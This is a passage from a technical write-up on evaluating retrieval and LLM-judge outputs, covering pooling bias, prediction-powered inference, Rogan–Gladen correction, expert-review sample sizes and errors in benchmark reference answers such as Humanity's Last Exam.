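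The organisers used pooling instead. They combined the top 100 documents from each of 71 sets of search results, removed the duplicates, and had assessors judge the remaining 86,830 query-document pairs, about 0.3% of the total. The scoring treats unjudged documents as irrelevant. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes the process. With a fixed budget, there is a trade-off between how far down each list the assessors read and how many systems contribute (*How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?*, 2023).

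Every document outside the pool has a sampling probability of zero. This has little effect on the scores of systems that contributed to the pool, because the assessors read the top of their lists, but it can lower the score of a system evaluated later. Suppose a new system returns ten documents for a topic. Seven are in the pool, and five of those are relevant. If two of the three outside the pool are also relevant, the system's true precision is 0.7, but it scores 0.5 because unjudged documents count as irrelevant.

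Organisers can estimate this bias by treating a past participant as a newcomer. They delete the relevant documents that only this participant found and see how far its score falls. For TREC-8, the scores of fully automatic systems barely changed, probably because people who refined their searches by hand had found so many of the relevant documents.

Voorhees and colleagues also tested the collection directly. They combined the results of three neural search systems and two keyword baselines with 52 old sets of results that had never contributed to the pool. Assessors judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant. The researchers then ranked all 134 sets of results with the old judgements and again with the new ones. The two rankings by mean average precision were almost identical, with a Kendall's tau of 0.993 (1 means the same order).

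Shallower or less varied pools do worse. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues, 2020) simulated pools and found that those built only from traditional systems can give a biased picture of neural ones. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 systems from six families. For each family in turn, it removed the documents that only that family had found. On TREC-COVID, a collection about the coronavirus, ten pairs of systems swapped places in the ranking. The largest penalty was 0.055 on nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the list. On a set of general questions, no pairs swapped.

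BioASQ's pools are closer to these cases than to TREC-8's, because a system may return at most ten articles per question. The good result for TREC-8 depended on reading 100 documents deep, so it offers little reassurance to someone testing a new model on old BioASQ questions.

Nelson and colleagues' remedy is to judge the documents each new system adds to the pool and reuse all earlier judgements. This is practical because an LLM, GPT-4.1, does the judging. But TREC-COVID was also the collection where the LLM's ranking of systems agreed least with the human assessors' ranking (a Spearman correlation of 0.69 on nDCG@10, compared with 0.91 or more on the other three collections). For biomedical searches, the remedy may replace a bias against new systems with errors by the LLM. Having experts judge the new documents would avoid both problems, but they would have to be available whenever somebody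 tests a new system.

### An audit of 50 outputs out of 480

Teams also leave outputs out by auditing only the data that is easiest to check. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied whether language models warn that a correlation doesn't prove a cause. Four models answered six prompts, such as one about a firm where reports took 40% less time to write after it adopted AI. Each prompt had an academic version and one asking for business advice, and each model answered both ten times, giving 480 responses. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models, scored them all from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as cautious.

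To check the judge, Okumura rated 50 responses without seeing its marks. The two sets of marks agreed 90% of the time and never differed by more than one point, with a kappa of 0.79. All 50 came from the 60 responses Claude Opus 4.7 gave to requests for business advice, so the check covered none of the other 420 responses.

Okumura acknowledges most of the resulting limits:

- The audit can't detect whether the judge favours its own answers, because it includes no other model's answers for comparison.
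- It doesn't cover the academic prompts. The study's main finding is that caution fell from between 92% and 100% on these to between 7% and 18% on requests for advice, and nobody checked the higher figures.
- The only rater was the person who wrote the marking scale. The agreement shows that the judge and Okumura read the scale alike, but not that a second economist would read it the same way.

The 50 responses also have limited variety because they answer only six prompts. The judge found 11 of the 60 responses in this group cautious, and ten of those answered the same prompt. Someone who passed every answer to that prompt and failed all the others would match the judge's pass/fail decisions on 59 of the 60. High agreement between the raters here may therefore be largely due to both noticing one unusual prompt.

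The main finding probably holds despite these objections. The judge would have to be wrong about most of the responses in one of the two conditions to produce a drop of more than 80 points by mistake. Smaller differences are less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 gave cautious advice in 18% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%, a gap of seven responses, and the audit included no Gemini responses.

The same effort could have covered the whole study. Four models, two versions and six prompts make 48 combinations, each with ten responses. Drawing one response at random from each would take 48 reviews and give every response a one in ten chance of being reviewed.

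## How many expert reviews are needed, and how to combine them with automated scores

Suppose an LLM judge scores all 2,000 paragraphs that a system wrote, and experts score a random 100 of them. The judge's average covers every paragraph but may be too high or too low. The experts' average doesn't have this problem, but it depends on which 100 paragraphs were picked. Combining the two gives a better estimate than either alone.

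### Correcting the judge's average

The calculation starts with the judge's average over all N outputs and adds the average gap between expert and judge on the n outputs in the audit sample:

estimate = (average judge mark over all N outputs) + (average of expert mark − judge mark over the n reviewed outputs)

Here are some invented marks on BioASQ's scale from 1 to 5:

| | All 2,000 paragraphs | The 100 reviewed paragraphs |
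|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Experts' average | Unknown | 3.8 |

The experts marked the reviewed paragraphs 0.5 lower than the judge did, so the estimate is 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7. This is lower than the 3.8 from the experts' marks alone because the judge gave the 100 reviewed paragraphs higher marks than the rest, which suggests they were slightly better. Active statistical inference uses the same estimate, but here every output is equally likely to be sampled.

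The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. If the judge is half a mark too generous on average, the average gap in a random sample will tend to be −0.5, which cancels the error. A judge that gave every paragraph a 5 would neither improve nor worsen the estimate, because its average of 5 plus the gap of −1.2 gives 3.8, exactly the experts' average.

This only works if the audit sample is random and the judge doesn't change in response to it. If a team adjusts the judge's prompt until its marks match the experts' on those 100 paragraphs, the gap between judge and experts will be smaller on them than on the other 1,900. The team therefore needs separate expert ratings for tuning the judge and for correcting its scores.

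The variance of the estimate is:

variance = σ² / N + σ_gap² × (1/n − 1/N)

Here σ² is the variance of the experts' marks and σ_gap² is the variance of the gap. The first term would remain even if experts read every output, because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of those it could have included. The second term arises because experts read only n outputs. If the standard deviation is 0.9 for the experts' marks and 0.5 for the gap, the 95% interval for the example is 3.7 ± 0.10. The 100 expert marks alone would give 3.8 ± 0.18. Without the judge, experts would have to read about 290 paragraphs to narrow the interval to ± 0.10.

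*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its current name, often shortened to PPI. The paper extended the method from averages to medians and regression coefficients, and proved that the intervals are valid whatever model makes the predictions. Its variance formula keeps the n reviewed outputs separate from the N others, which makes little difference when N is much larger than n. In a separate check, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that PPI's intervals contained the true value as often as they should, while those from an earlier method for correcting predictions did so only under very strong assumptions.

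The idea is much older. Survey statisticians call it the difference estimator and use it to combine rough information about a whole population with careful measurements of a few members. Kim reaches the same idea from research on missing data, treating the expert marks on unread outputs as missing. Kim uses a "doubly robust" estimator, which is valid if either the predictions of the missing marks or the probabilities of observing them are right. The second condition always holds because the benchmark's makers set the sampling probabilities themselves.

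### Giving a weak judge less weight

A bad automated judge can make an estimate less precise than expert reviews alone if the estimate gives the judge's marks full weight. Suppose the judge's marks have the same variance as the experts' marks but are uncorrelated with them. The difference between the two then has twice the variance of the experts' marks, so 100 expert reviews give only about as much precision as 50 would without the judge.

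A later version, PPI++, avoids this with a weight λ:

estimate = (experts' average on the sample) + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best value is roughly the slope of the line that predicts expert marks from judge marks, which is 0 for the random judge. If N is much larger than n, the variance with the best weight is approximately:

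variance = σ² × (1 − R²) / n

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb that an automated judge reduces the number of expert reviews needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the experts' marks on the same outputs. For example, an R² of 0.5 cuts the number of expert reviews by about half.

R² can differ greatly from agreement. The judge that always marks one point too high never agrees with the expert, but its R² is 1 because its error is perfectly predictable. In the LongDS-Bench audit, where agreement was 93%, R² works out to 0.75. If only 10% of the answers were correct, R² would fall to about 0.45, and kappa would fall too.

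### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Another correction comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For an LLM judge that passes or fails answers, *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that it passes, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge's pass rate p is:

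p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language-model judges and add an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the two error rates. In one example, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half the answers are correct, it passes 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% of them, and the correction gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 50%. This judge overstates the scores of systems with a true accuracy below 75% and understates the scores of those above it.

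*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 expert scientists, applied the correction to a model that judged whether two points from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. On pairs with known answers, the model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 10% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1%. The study used these two accuracy rates for 65,704 pairs and acknowledged that this assumes the rates are the same across all the pairs.

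The formula becomes unstable when the judge is weak or when the error rates come from few expert marks. Several 2026 studies got impossible results:

- In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy figures came out above 100%.
- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimate of specificity for one film catalogue depended on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.
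- In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. With p = 0, the formula can only give zero or a negative number.

PPI would have handled the last case if the human reviews had come from a random sample, because it adds the defects that people find to the judge's count of zero.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the methods directly. They prove that, with large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. They then tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The task was to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using a random 10% of the votes and the verdicts of an LLM judge.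 The 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |
| PPI | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |

The ranking of the methods is clear, but the test also shows that a weak judge helps little. The judges' sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is chance level and 2 is perfect. Each estimate used 41 to 49 human votes. An ordinary confidence interval from those votes alone would be at most about 26 points wide, so even PPI++ was no better than ignoring the judge.

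Lee and colleagues calculate when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats expert-only review. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. When both are 90%, the correction is worthwhile if the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set of comparisons.

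Rogan–Gladen has an advantage if the expert marks come from a different set of outputs. Suppose experts checked the judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, using an old test where 75% of the answers were correct. The judge's two kinds of error cancelled out, so the average gap between its scores and the experts' was zero. On a new test where only 50% of the answers are correct, the judge gives a score of 60%. PPI adds the old gap of zero and leaves the score at 60%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%. This correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on both tests. Developers who can draw a fresh audit sample from the outputs they are scoring are better off with PPI++.

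The judge's error rates can't be calculated from a sample balanced by its verdict without reweighting. In the LongDS-Bench audit, the raw counts give a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.91. Using these to correct the judge's average pass rate of 41% gives 37%, but the correctly weighted estimate was 39%.

### Kim's formula for the number of reviews

To plan a study, a team first decides how precise the result should be. Let n* be the number of expert reviews that would give this precision without a judge. For example, 200 reviews put a pass rate near 50% within about 7 percentage points. Kim sets the variance of the combined estimate equal to σ²/n* and gets:

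N/n* = 1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − R²)

Here π = n/N is the sampling probability, and N includes the reviewed outputs. Solving for the number of reviews gives:

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 outputs, experts need to review 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7) = 64.5, or 65 of them. With 400 outputs, they need to review 93. The table below extends the example to other values of R²:

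| R² | N = 400 | N = 1,000 | N = 2,000 | No limit on N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 149 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 112 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 25 | 22 | 20 |

A judge with an R² of 0 doesn't reduce the number of expert reviews needed, no matter how many outputs it scores. For any other judge, the number of reviews can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in Kim's example. Most of the reduction comes from the first outputs scored. In that example, scoring an unlimited number of outputs instead of 2,000 would remove only five more reviews. Once the judge has scored about ten times n* outputs, improving it usually helps more than generating more outputs.

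The same formula shows what additional reviews buy. The table assumes a pass rate near 50%, 2,000 outputs and an R² of 0.7, and gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points:

| Expert reviews | Experts alone | Experts and judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 | ±7.8 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±5.7 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±4.2 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±3.3 |

Doubling the number of reviews never halves the margin of error. Even if experts read all 2,000 outputs, the margin would still be ±2.2 points, because a different set of questions would give a somewhat different score.

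Automated scores help much less on small benchmarks. A system in BioASQ writes about 70 paragraphs per batch. In such batches, Hijazi and colleagues found that the best correlations between judge and expert scores were around 0.5, so R² would be about 0.25. Experts would then have to read 58 of the 70 paragraphs to match the precision of 60 expert reviews alone, a saving of two reviews.

### Dividing the reviews between groups

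If a judge predicts expert marks well on some kinds of output and poorly on others, experts should read a larger share of the kinds it predicts poorly. As in active statistical inference, the best sampling probability for each kind is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on it. If expert marks have the same variance in every kind, that probability is proportional to √(1 − R²), with R² measured within each kind.

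Kim's example has two groups of 500 outputs, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and a target of n* = 200:

| Design | Reviews, R² = 0.8 | Reviews, R² = 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best allocation | 33 | 61 | 94 |
| Same share of each group | about 51 | about 51 | about 101 |
| Mostly the group the judge predicts well | 150 | 45 | 195 |

The best allocation needs only about seven fewer reviews than uniform sampling. The last design also reaches the target, but uses more than twice as many reviews as necessary. In Kim's comparisons, the largest reduction relative to uniform sampling was 12.9%, for groups with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1. For groups with values of 0.6 and 0.3, it was barely 2%.

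A team also has to estimate R² separately for each group, which could easily take more expert time than the allocation saves. Uniform sampling is the sensible default unless earlier audits have shown that the judge is much worse on one kind of output.

### 5,000 automated labels that were worth about 40 human ones

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, measured how much a large number of automated labels adds to a small number of human ones. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and then writes an answer from what it finds. The questions came from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

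They started with 200 questions that had human labels for two things: whether the search found all the necessary documents and whether the answer was correct. They then added up to 5,000 questions labelled only by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and combined the labels in a statistical model that estimates the judge's error rates. One quantity they estimated was the share of correct answers. The other was the share of cases in which the system behaved properly, by answering correctly when the search had succeeded and declining to answer when it had failed. The table gives the widths of the 95% intervals and the average errors, in percentage points:

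| Judge-only questions added | Width, correct answers | Error, correct answers | Width, proper behaviour | Error, proper behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 11.8 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 11.5 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 1.7 |

The intervals became slightly narrower, but the average errors hardly changed. The judge passed 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones.

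Kim's formula predicts this result well. For pass/fail marks, R² follows from the judge's error rates:

R² = θ × (1 − θ) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (p × (1 − p))

About 30% of the system's answers were correct, but the judge passed 57%. (The paper's calibration table gives 21% correct, but this appears to be the success rate of the search, and only 30% fits the judge's other figures.) At these rates, R² is about 0.17, and the formula gives widths of 11.7 and 11.4 points for the two larger samples, almost exactly what the study found. The 5,000 automated labels were equivalent to about 40 extra human labels, and more automated labels could not have raised that above about 42. With an R² of 0.7, the same 5,000 labels would have been equivalent to about 410.

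### When the plan rests on a wrong R²

The number of reviews needed depends on R², which Kim suggests estimating in a pilot study. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 50 outputs give an R² of 0.70, the 95% interval is about 0.53 to 0.82. In Kim's example with 2,000 outputs, the number of reviews needed could then be anywhere from 40 to 100. An R² of 0.70 would call for 65 reviews. If R² was really 0.53, those 65 would give the precision of 133 expert reviews instead of 200.

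The estimate would still be unbiased, but the interval calculated from the actual gaps would be wider than planned, so the team would notice. Kim advises calculating n with a deliberately low R² or a range of R² values. A pilot also has to resemble the full evaluation, since R² depends on the mix of good and bad answers as well as on the judge.

Very small review counts from the formula are risky even when R² is correct. When half of the outputs are correct, a judge that gives 2.5% of all outputs the wrong pass/fail score has an R² of about 0.9, and the table above gives 22 reviews for 2,000 outputs. But 22 randomly chosen outputs have a 57% chance of containing none of the judge's mistakes. The gaps would then all be zero, and the interval would be calculated as if the judge were perfect.

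*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports that, in simulations with few expert marks, the standard test for a difference between two systems can too often find differences that don't exist. The paper offers a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. This test is more reliable in small samples but less likely to detect a real difference. The paper also warns that using the same marks to choose the weight λ and calculate the interval can make the interval too narrow.

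The formula also treats expert marks as the truth. If the experts are half a mark too generous, the combined estimate will be too, and more reviews won't correct it. Kim recommends the approach for well-defined qualities, where differences between raters are mostly noise.

### Comparing two systems

Most benchmarks compare systems, and their audit samples have to include outputs from each system because a judge's bias can differ between them. In K-Bench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol showed self-preference as a judge, and a correction based only on other models' outputs would leave that advantage in place.

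Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared correction can fail. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose correct answers are known. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead according to two LLM judges:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
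|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate audit samples | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, hardly better than guessing. The uncorrected scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error larger. In both cases the 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the result. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but with Mistral Large the interval was very wide, from −64 to +53 points.

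PPI++ correctly identified which system was ahead but overstated its lead. The method is unbiased over many random samples, so the error may be due to chance in which questions were selected for the audit. Fiedler takes it as a sign that no method is safe when the judge is this weak, and recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each system and the difference between them.

Comparing two systems also takes far more expert reviews than scoring one. Chen and colleagues' power analysis gives the formula for two independent samples. Without automated scores, experts would need to review about 1,570 outputs per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between pass rates near 50%. With plenty of automated scores and an R² of 0.7, they would need to review about 470 per system, or 118 for a ten-point difference.

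Having experts read both systems' answers to the same questions usually reduces the number of reviews needed. In Gao and colleagues' tests on six sets of human ratings from an annual machine translation competition, using different texts for the two systems instead of the same ones raised the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the set. With one LLM-based metric, 95% intervals from automated scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, while intervals that combined automated scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time.

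In a paired comparison, the saving depends on how well the judge predicts the difference in marks between two answers to the same question. A judge might have a high R² for each system just because it recognises hard questions, on which both systems do badly. Subtracting one system's marks from the other's removes this shared effect, and the judge may then save almost nothing, so a pilot for a comparison has to measure R² on the differences. When ranking many systems, organisers often use early results to decide which two systems people should compare next. Most of the methods above assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends them to rankings where it does.

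## Errors in the questions, the reference answers and the experts' own judgements

The methods above correct automated scores by moving them towards the experts' marks, so the result can only be as good as the experts and the reference answers they approved. A wrong reference answer does more harm than an error-prone judge, because it affects every system tested and an audit against that answer won't reveal it.

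### Half a million items and a 10% check

In *BioProBench*, Liu and colleagues turned 26,933 protocols from six sources into 556,171 task items, about 21 per protocol. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote the multiple-choice questions, planted errors in protocol steps and drafted the protocol-writing tasks. The step-ordering items came from shuffling the original steps. Three automated filters followed:

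1. Structural checks confirmed, for example, that step numbers were valid and that each answer belonged to its question.
2. Templates and a measure of similarity in meaning caught items whose generated answer did not match the reference answer, and the pipeline removed them.
3. For difficult cases, the pipeline generated the item again and kept the best version.

More than five biologists with PhDs then reviewed a random tenth of the items, about 55,600, for safety, terminology and scientific validity. At two minutes per item, five reviewers would each need more than nine weeks of full-time work.

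The main text does not include the number of items the biologists rejected, although a random sample of 55,600 would be enough to estimate the error rate almost exactly. If 2% had failed, the margin of error would be about 0.1 percentage points, and one could expect about 10,000 faulty items among the 500,000 unread ones. A sample of 400 would have given a margin of 1.4 points, which is enough for most purposes. Reading the other 55,200 is useful only for removing faults, and only from the items read.

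The filters can also only check an item against the protocol it came from, so if the published protocol has a misprint, all 21 or so of its items may repeat it. For the error-correction task, DeepSeek-V3 altered some steps to create errors, and unaltered steps served as correct examples. A change that makes no difference in the lab would therefore still count as an error, while a step that was wrong in the original would count as correct. BioLP-bench has the same problem with errors that were not introduced deliberately.

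Liu and colleagues tested the LLM judge that compares a model's explanation of an error with the reference explanation. They report 94.21% agreement between the judge and human experts on 200 random items. No whole number of items out of 200 gives that figure, but 179 out of 190 does, so they may have left some out. The test shows that the judge can tell whether two explanations match, but it would not reveal whether the reference explanation was wrong.

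### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Far more expert effort went into each question in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The questions are multiple-choice or have short, exact answers, so they are easy to mark and the main risk is errors in the questions themselves. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews, and organisers or trained reviewers then approved the final set. But the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

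In July 2025, FutureHouse published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, it covered 321 text-only questions and used FutureHouse's literature-searching agent, Crow, and independent experts. Published papers directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post that quotes the audit, puts the contradicted share at 29% ± 3.7 points, or about 93 questions.

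That margin is narrower than the five points expected for a random sample of 321. Since the audit apparently covered every question of this type, the margin probably reflects doubt about Crow's verdicts rather than sampling error. If the experts checked a random sample, the difference between their verdicts and Crow's could be used to correct the count for all 321, just as expert marks are used to correct an LLM judge's scores.

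FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the benchmark. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and they could submit a question only if leading models failed it. This rule favours questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed. If 3% of the attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong reference answer, nearly all of these would have passed the filter and made up 16% of the questions sent to reviewers. The real share could differ, since one question may account for several attempts, but the filter can turn a low error rate among contributors into a high one in the test.

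Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They had already audited two samples of 300 questions. They used the first to find and fix common faults, and estimated from the second that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. After FutureHouse's audit, they reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. Several reviewers could look at each question, and its author could answer their objections. Counting a question as disputed whenever at least one reviewer dissented would have raised the rate to 25%.

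| Questions | Rule for counting an answer as disputed | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology, text only | FutureHouse's agent found conflicting papers, with checks by experts | 29% |
| Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer dissented | 25% |
| Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement remained after several reviews and the author's reply | 18% |
| Whole public set | Disagreement remained after the author's reply | 15.4% |

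Much of the gap between 29% and 18% may therefore come from the counting rule. If 18% of the answers are wrong, and two reviewers each mistakenly object to 4.5% of the correct ones, about 25% of the questions get at least one objection.

There are also reasons to doubt the lower figure. A question's author has a stake in defending an answer that earned them a prize or a place on the paper's author list. Phan and colleagues deliberately included questions based on contributors' own experiments, and outsiders often can't verify those answers, even if they are true. And if reviewers all share a misconception, they raise no objection, so the question never reaches its author. The true error rate in chemistry and biology is probably between 18% and 29%.

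Settling a single question can take a lot of work, as in a disputed example about snakeflies, a group of insects, and the species they might feed on in New Zealand. One objection in the forum discussion at *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* is that nobody has ever found a snakefly there. But the discussion also cites the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, which says that people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand around 1900 and that they failed to establish themselves. A reviewer with five minutes would be unlikely to find either fact.

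Even at an 18% error rate, a system that knew every correct answer would score only about 82% on these questions. A much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the reference answers or shared the contributors' mistakes. Weak systems lose far fewer points, since they would have missed most of the faulty questions anyway. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions, and Phan and colleagues announced a version they will keep updating.

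More time for review helps, and it also exposes a different kind of fault, where the material given does not point clearly enough to one answer. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems in OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro*, and their findings led OpenAI to change prompts and data and to redesign problems with this fault. The reference answer to such a problem may be defensible, but so is another answer, so checking the reference answer against the literature would not fix the fault.

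### What BioASQ's experts agree on

Krithara and colleagues compared pairs of BioASQ experts on a small subset of the questions from the first six years. The experts in a pair picked different evidence, with a mean F1 below 50% for both articles and snippets when the original expert's choices were the reference. But they wrote similar ideal answers, and when experts marked each other's anonymous paragraphs on the same scale as the systems' paragraphs, the average marks were high.

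Two experts can choose mostly different articles without either being wrong, because each needed only enough articles to answer with confidence, and a well-studied question may have dozens of suitable ones. But low overlap limits what we can conclude from the first round of scores. If two experts each choose four articles and have one in common, F1 is 2/8 = 0.25. If the second expert entered the competition as a system and listed the shared article first, average precision would also be 0.25. The best systems in 2026 averaged 0.24 in the preliminary scoring, so a competent human might do no better. BioASQ's later additions to the reference lists remove part of this penalty.

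The marks for paragraphs show that one expert usually accepts another's answer, but not whether two experts would give the same mark to a mediocre paragraph from a system. An LLM judge has to match expert marks on such paragraphs. Measuring how well experts agree on them would require two experts to mark the same system outputs independently.

The choice of experts may also affect scores. Nentidis and colleagues tentatively link the fall in the 2026 retrieval scores to new experts, who wrote 64% of the test questions (about 179 of 280) and had not contributed to the training data. This is plausible, because a system tuned on thousands of older questions also learns which kinds of articles and passages the earlier experts tended to pick.

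This explanation fits the article scores better than the snippet scores. The best systems' average article score fell from 0.323 in 2025 to 0.241 in 2026. If they still scored 0.323 on the returning experts' questions, they would have scored about 0.19 on the new experts' questions. The best snippet scores fell from 0.244 to 0.095, and the same calculation gives about 0.01 on the new experts' questions, which is hard to believe. Something else probably changed too, such as the topics or the length of the passages that experts marked. Scoring the two groups' questions separately would test the explanation directly.

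### When models outscore the experts

Models are also usually compared with human experts, who are busy and may skip questions. FutureHouse found that the people it recruited for LAB-Bench were often unwilling to attempt the cloning questions, which are long and need several steps of planning. LAB-Bench lets test-takers decline to answer, so it has to report the share of correct answers both among all questions and among those attempted.

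Suppose a biologist attempts 10 of 40 cloning questions and gets 8 right. The biologist scores 80% on the questions attempted and 20% on the whole set. A model that attempts all 40 and gets 20 right scores 50% on both measures. Neither measure compares them fairly, because people tend to skip the questions they find hardest, and a skipped question may reflect a lack of patience more than a lack of knowledge.

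Lennart Justen's 2025 study, *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, compared 27 models released up to April 2025 on eight biology tests. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on text-only virology questions. Several models matched or beat the expert scores on other tests, including LAB-Bench's cloning questions, though the experts' reluctance makes the cloning comparison weak. On some older tests, scores levelled off well below 100%, which Justen took as a sign of errors in the tests.

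Experts may still be able to mark models despite these results. An expert taking a broad test answers from memory or after a quick search, on topics that may be far from their own work, while an expert writing a reference answer chooses the topic and can spend hours on the evidence. Checking a proposed answer against a paper is also easier than producing an answer.

But when models get better, the meaning of a mismatch changes. Take a set of yes/no questions where 95% of the reference answers are correct, and assume that the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the reference answers. If the model's true accuracy is a, then:

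share marked wrong = a × 0.05 + (1 − a) × 0.95

In the first term the model is right and the reference answer is wrong. In the second it is the other way round.

| Model's true accuracy | Share marked wrong | Share of those where the reference answer is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23% | 17% |
| 90% | 14% | 32% |
| 98% | 6.8% | 72% |

The same reference answers that are good enough for the weakest model are nearly useless for studying the strongest model's mistakes. When a model is right 98% of the time, an expert who assumes that every mismatch is a model error would be wrong about most of them.

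Someone therefore has to look at the mismatches and decide who was right, a step known as *adjudication*. A sound procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Collect the questions on which any tested system disagrees with the reference answer.
2. Show an expert both answers in random order, without saying which is which, together with the evidence for each.
3. Let the expert choose between four verdicts: the reference answer is right, the system is right, both are defensible, or neither is.
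4. Have a second expert repeat the work on at least some of the questions, and ask the author of the question about the cases that remain open.
5. Correct the reference answers, drop the questions with no single answer, and score every system again.

Hiding the source in the second step matters because people tend to defer to a label they have already seen, in this case "expert". Evidence matters even more, because an expert who relies on memory may repeat the mistake in the reference answer. In their own reviews, Phan and colleagues found cases where only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter.

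If experts check reference answers only where one system disagrees with them, the corrected scores will favour that system. Its score rises whenever the experts find that its answer was right and the reference answer wrong, while other systems' correct answers to other questions with faulty reference answers still count as errors. Reviewing a random sample of the matches is also useful, because a system and a reference answer can share an error, for instance if both repeat a common textbook mistake.

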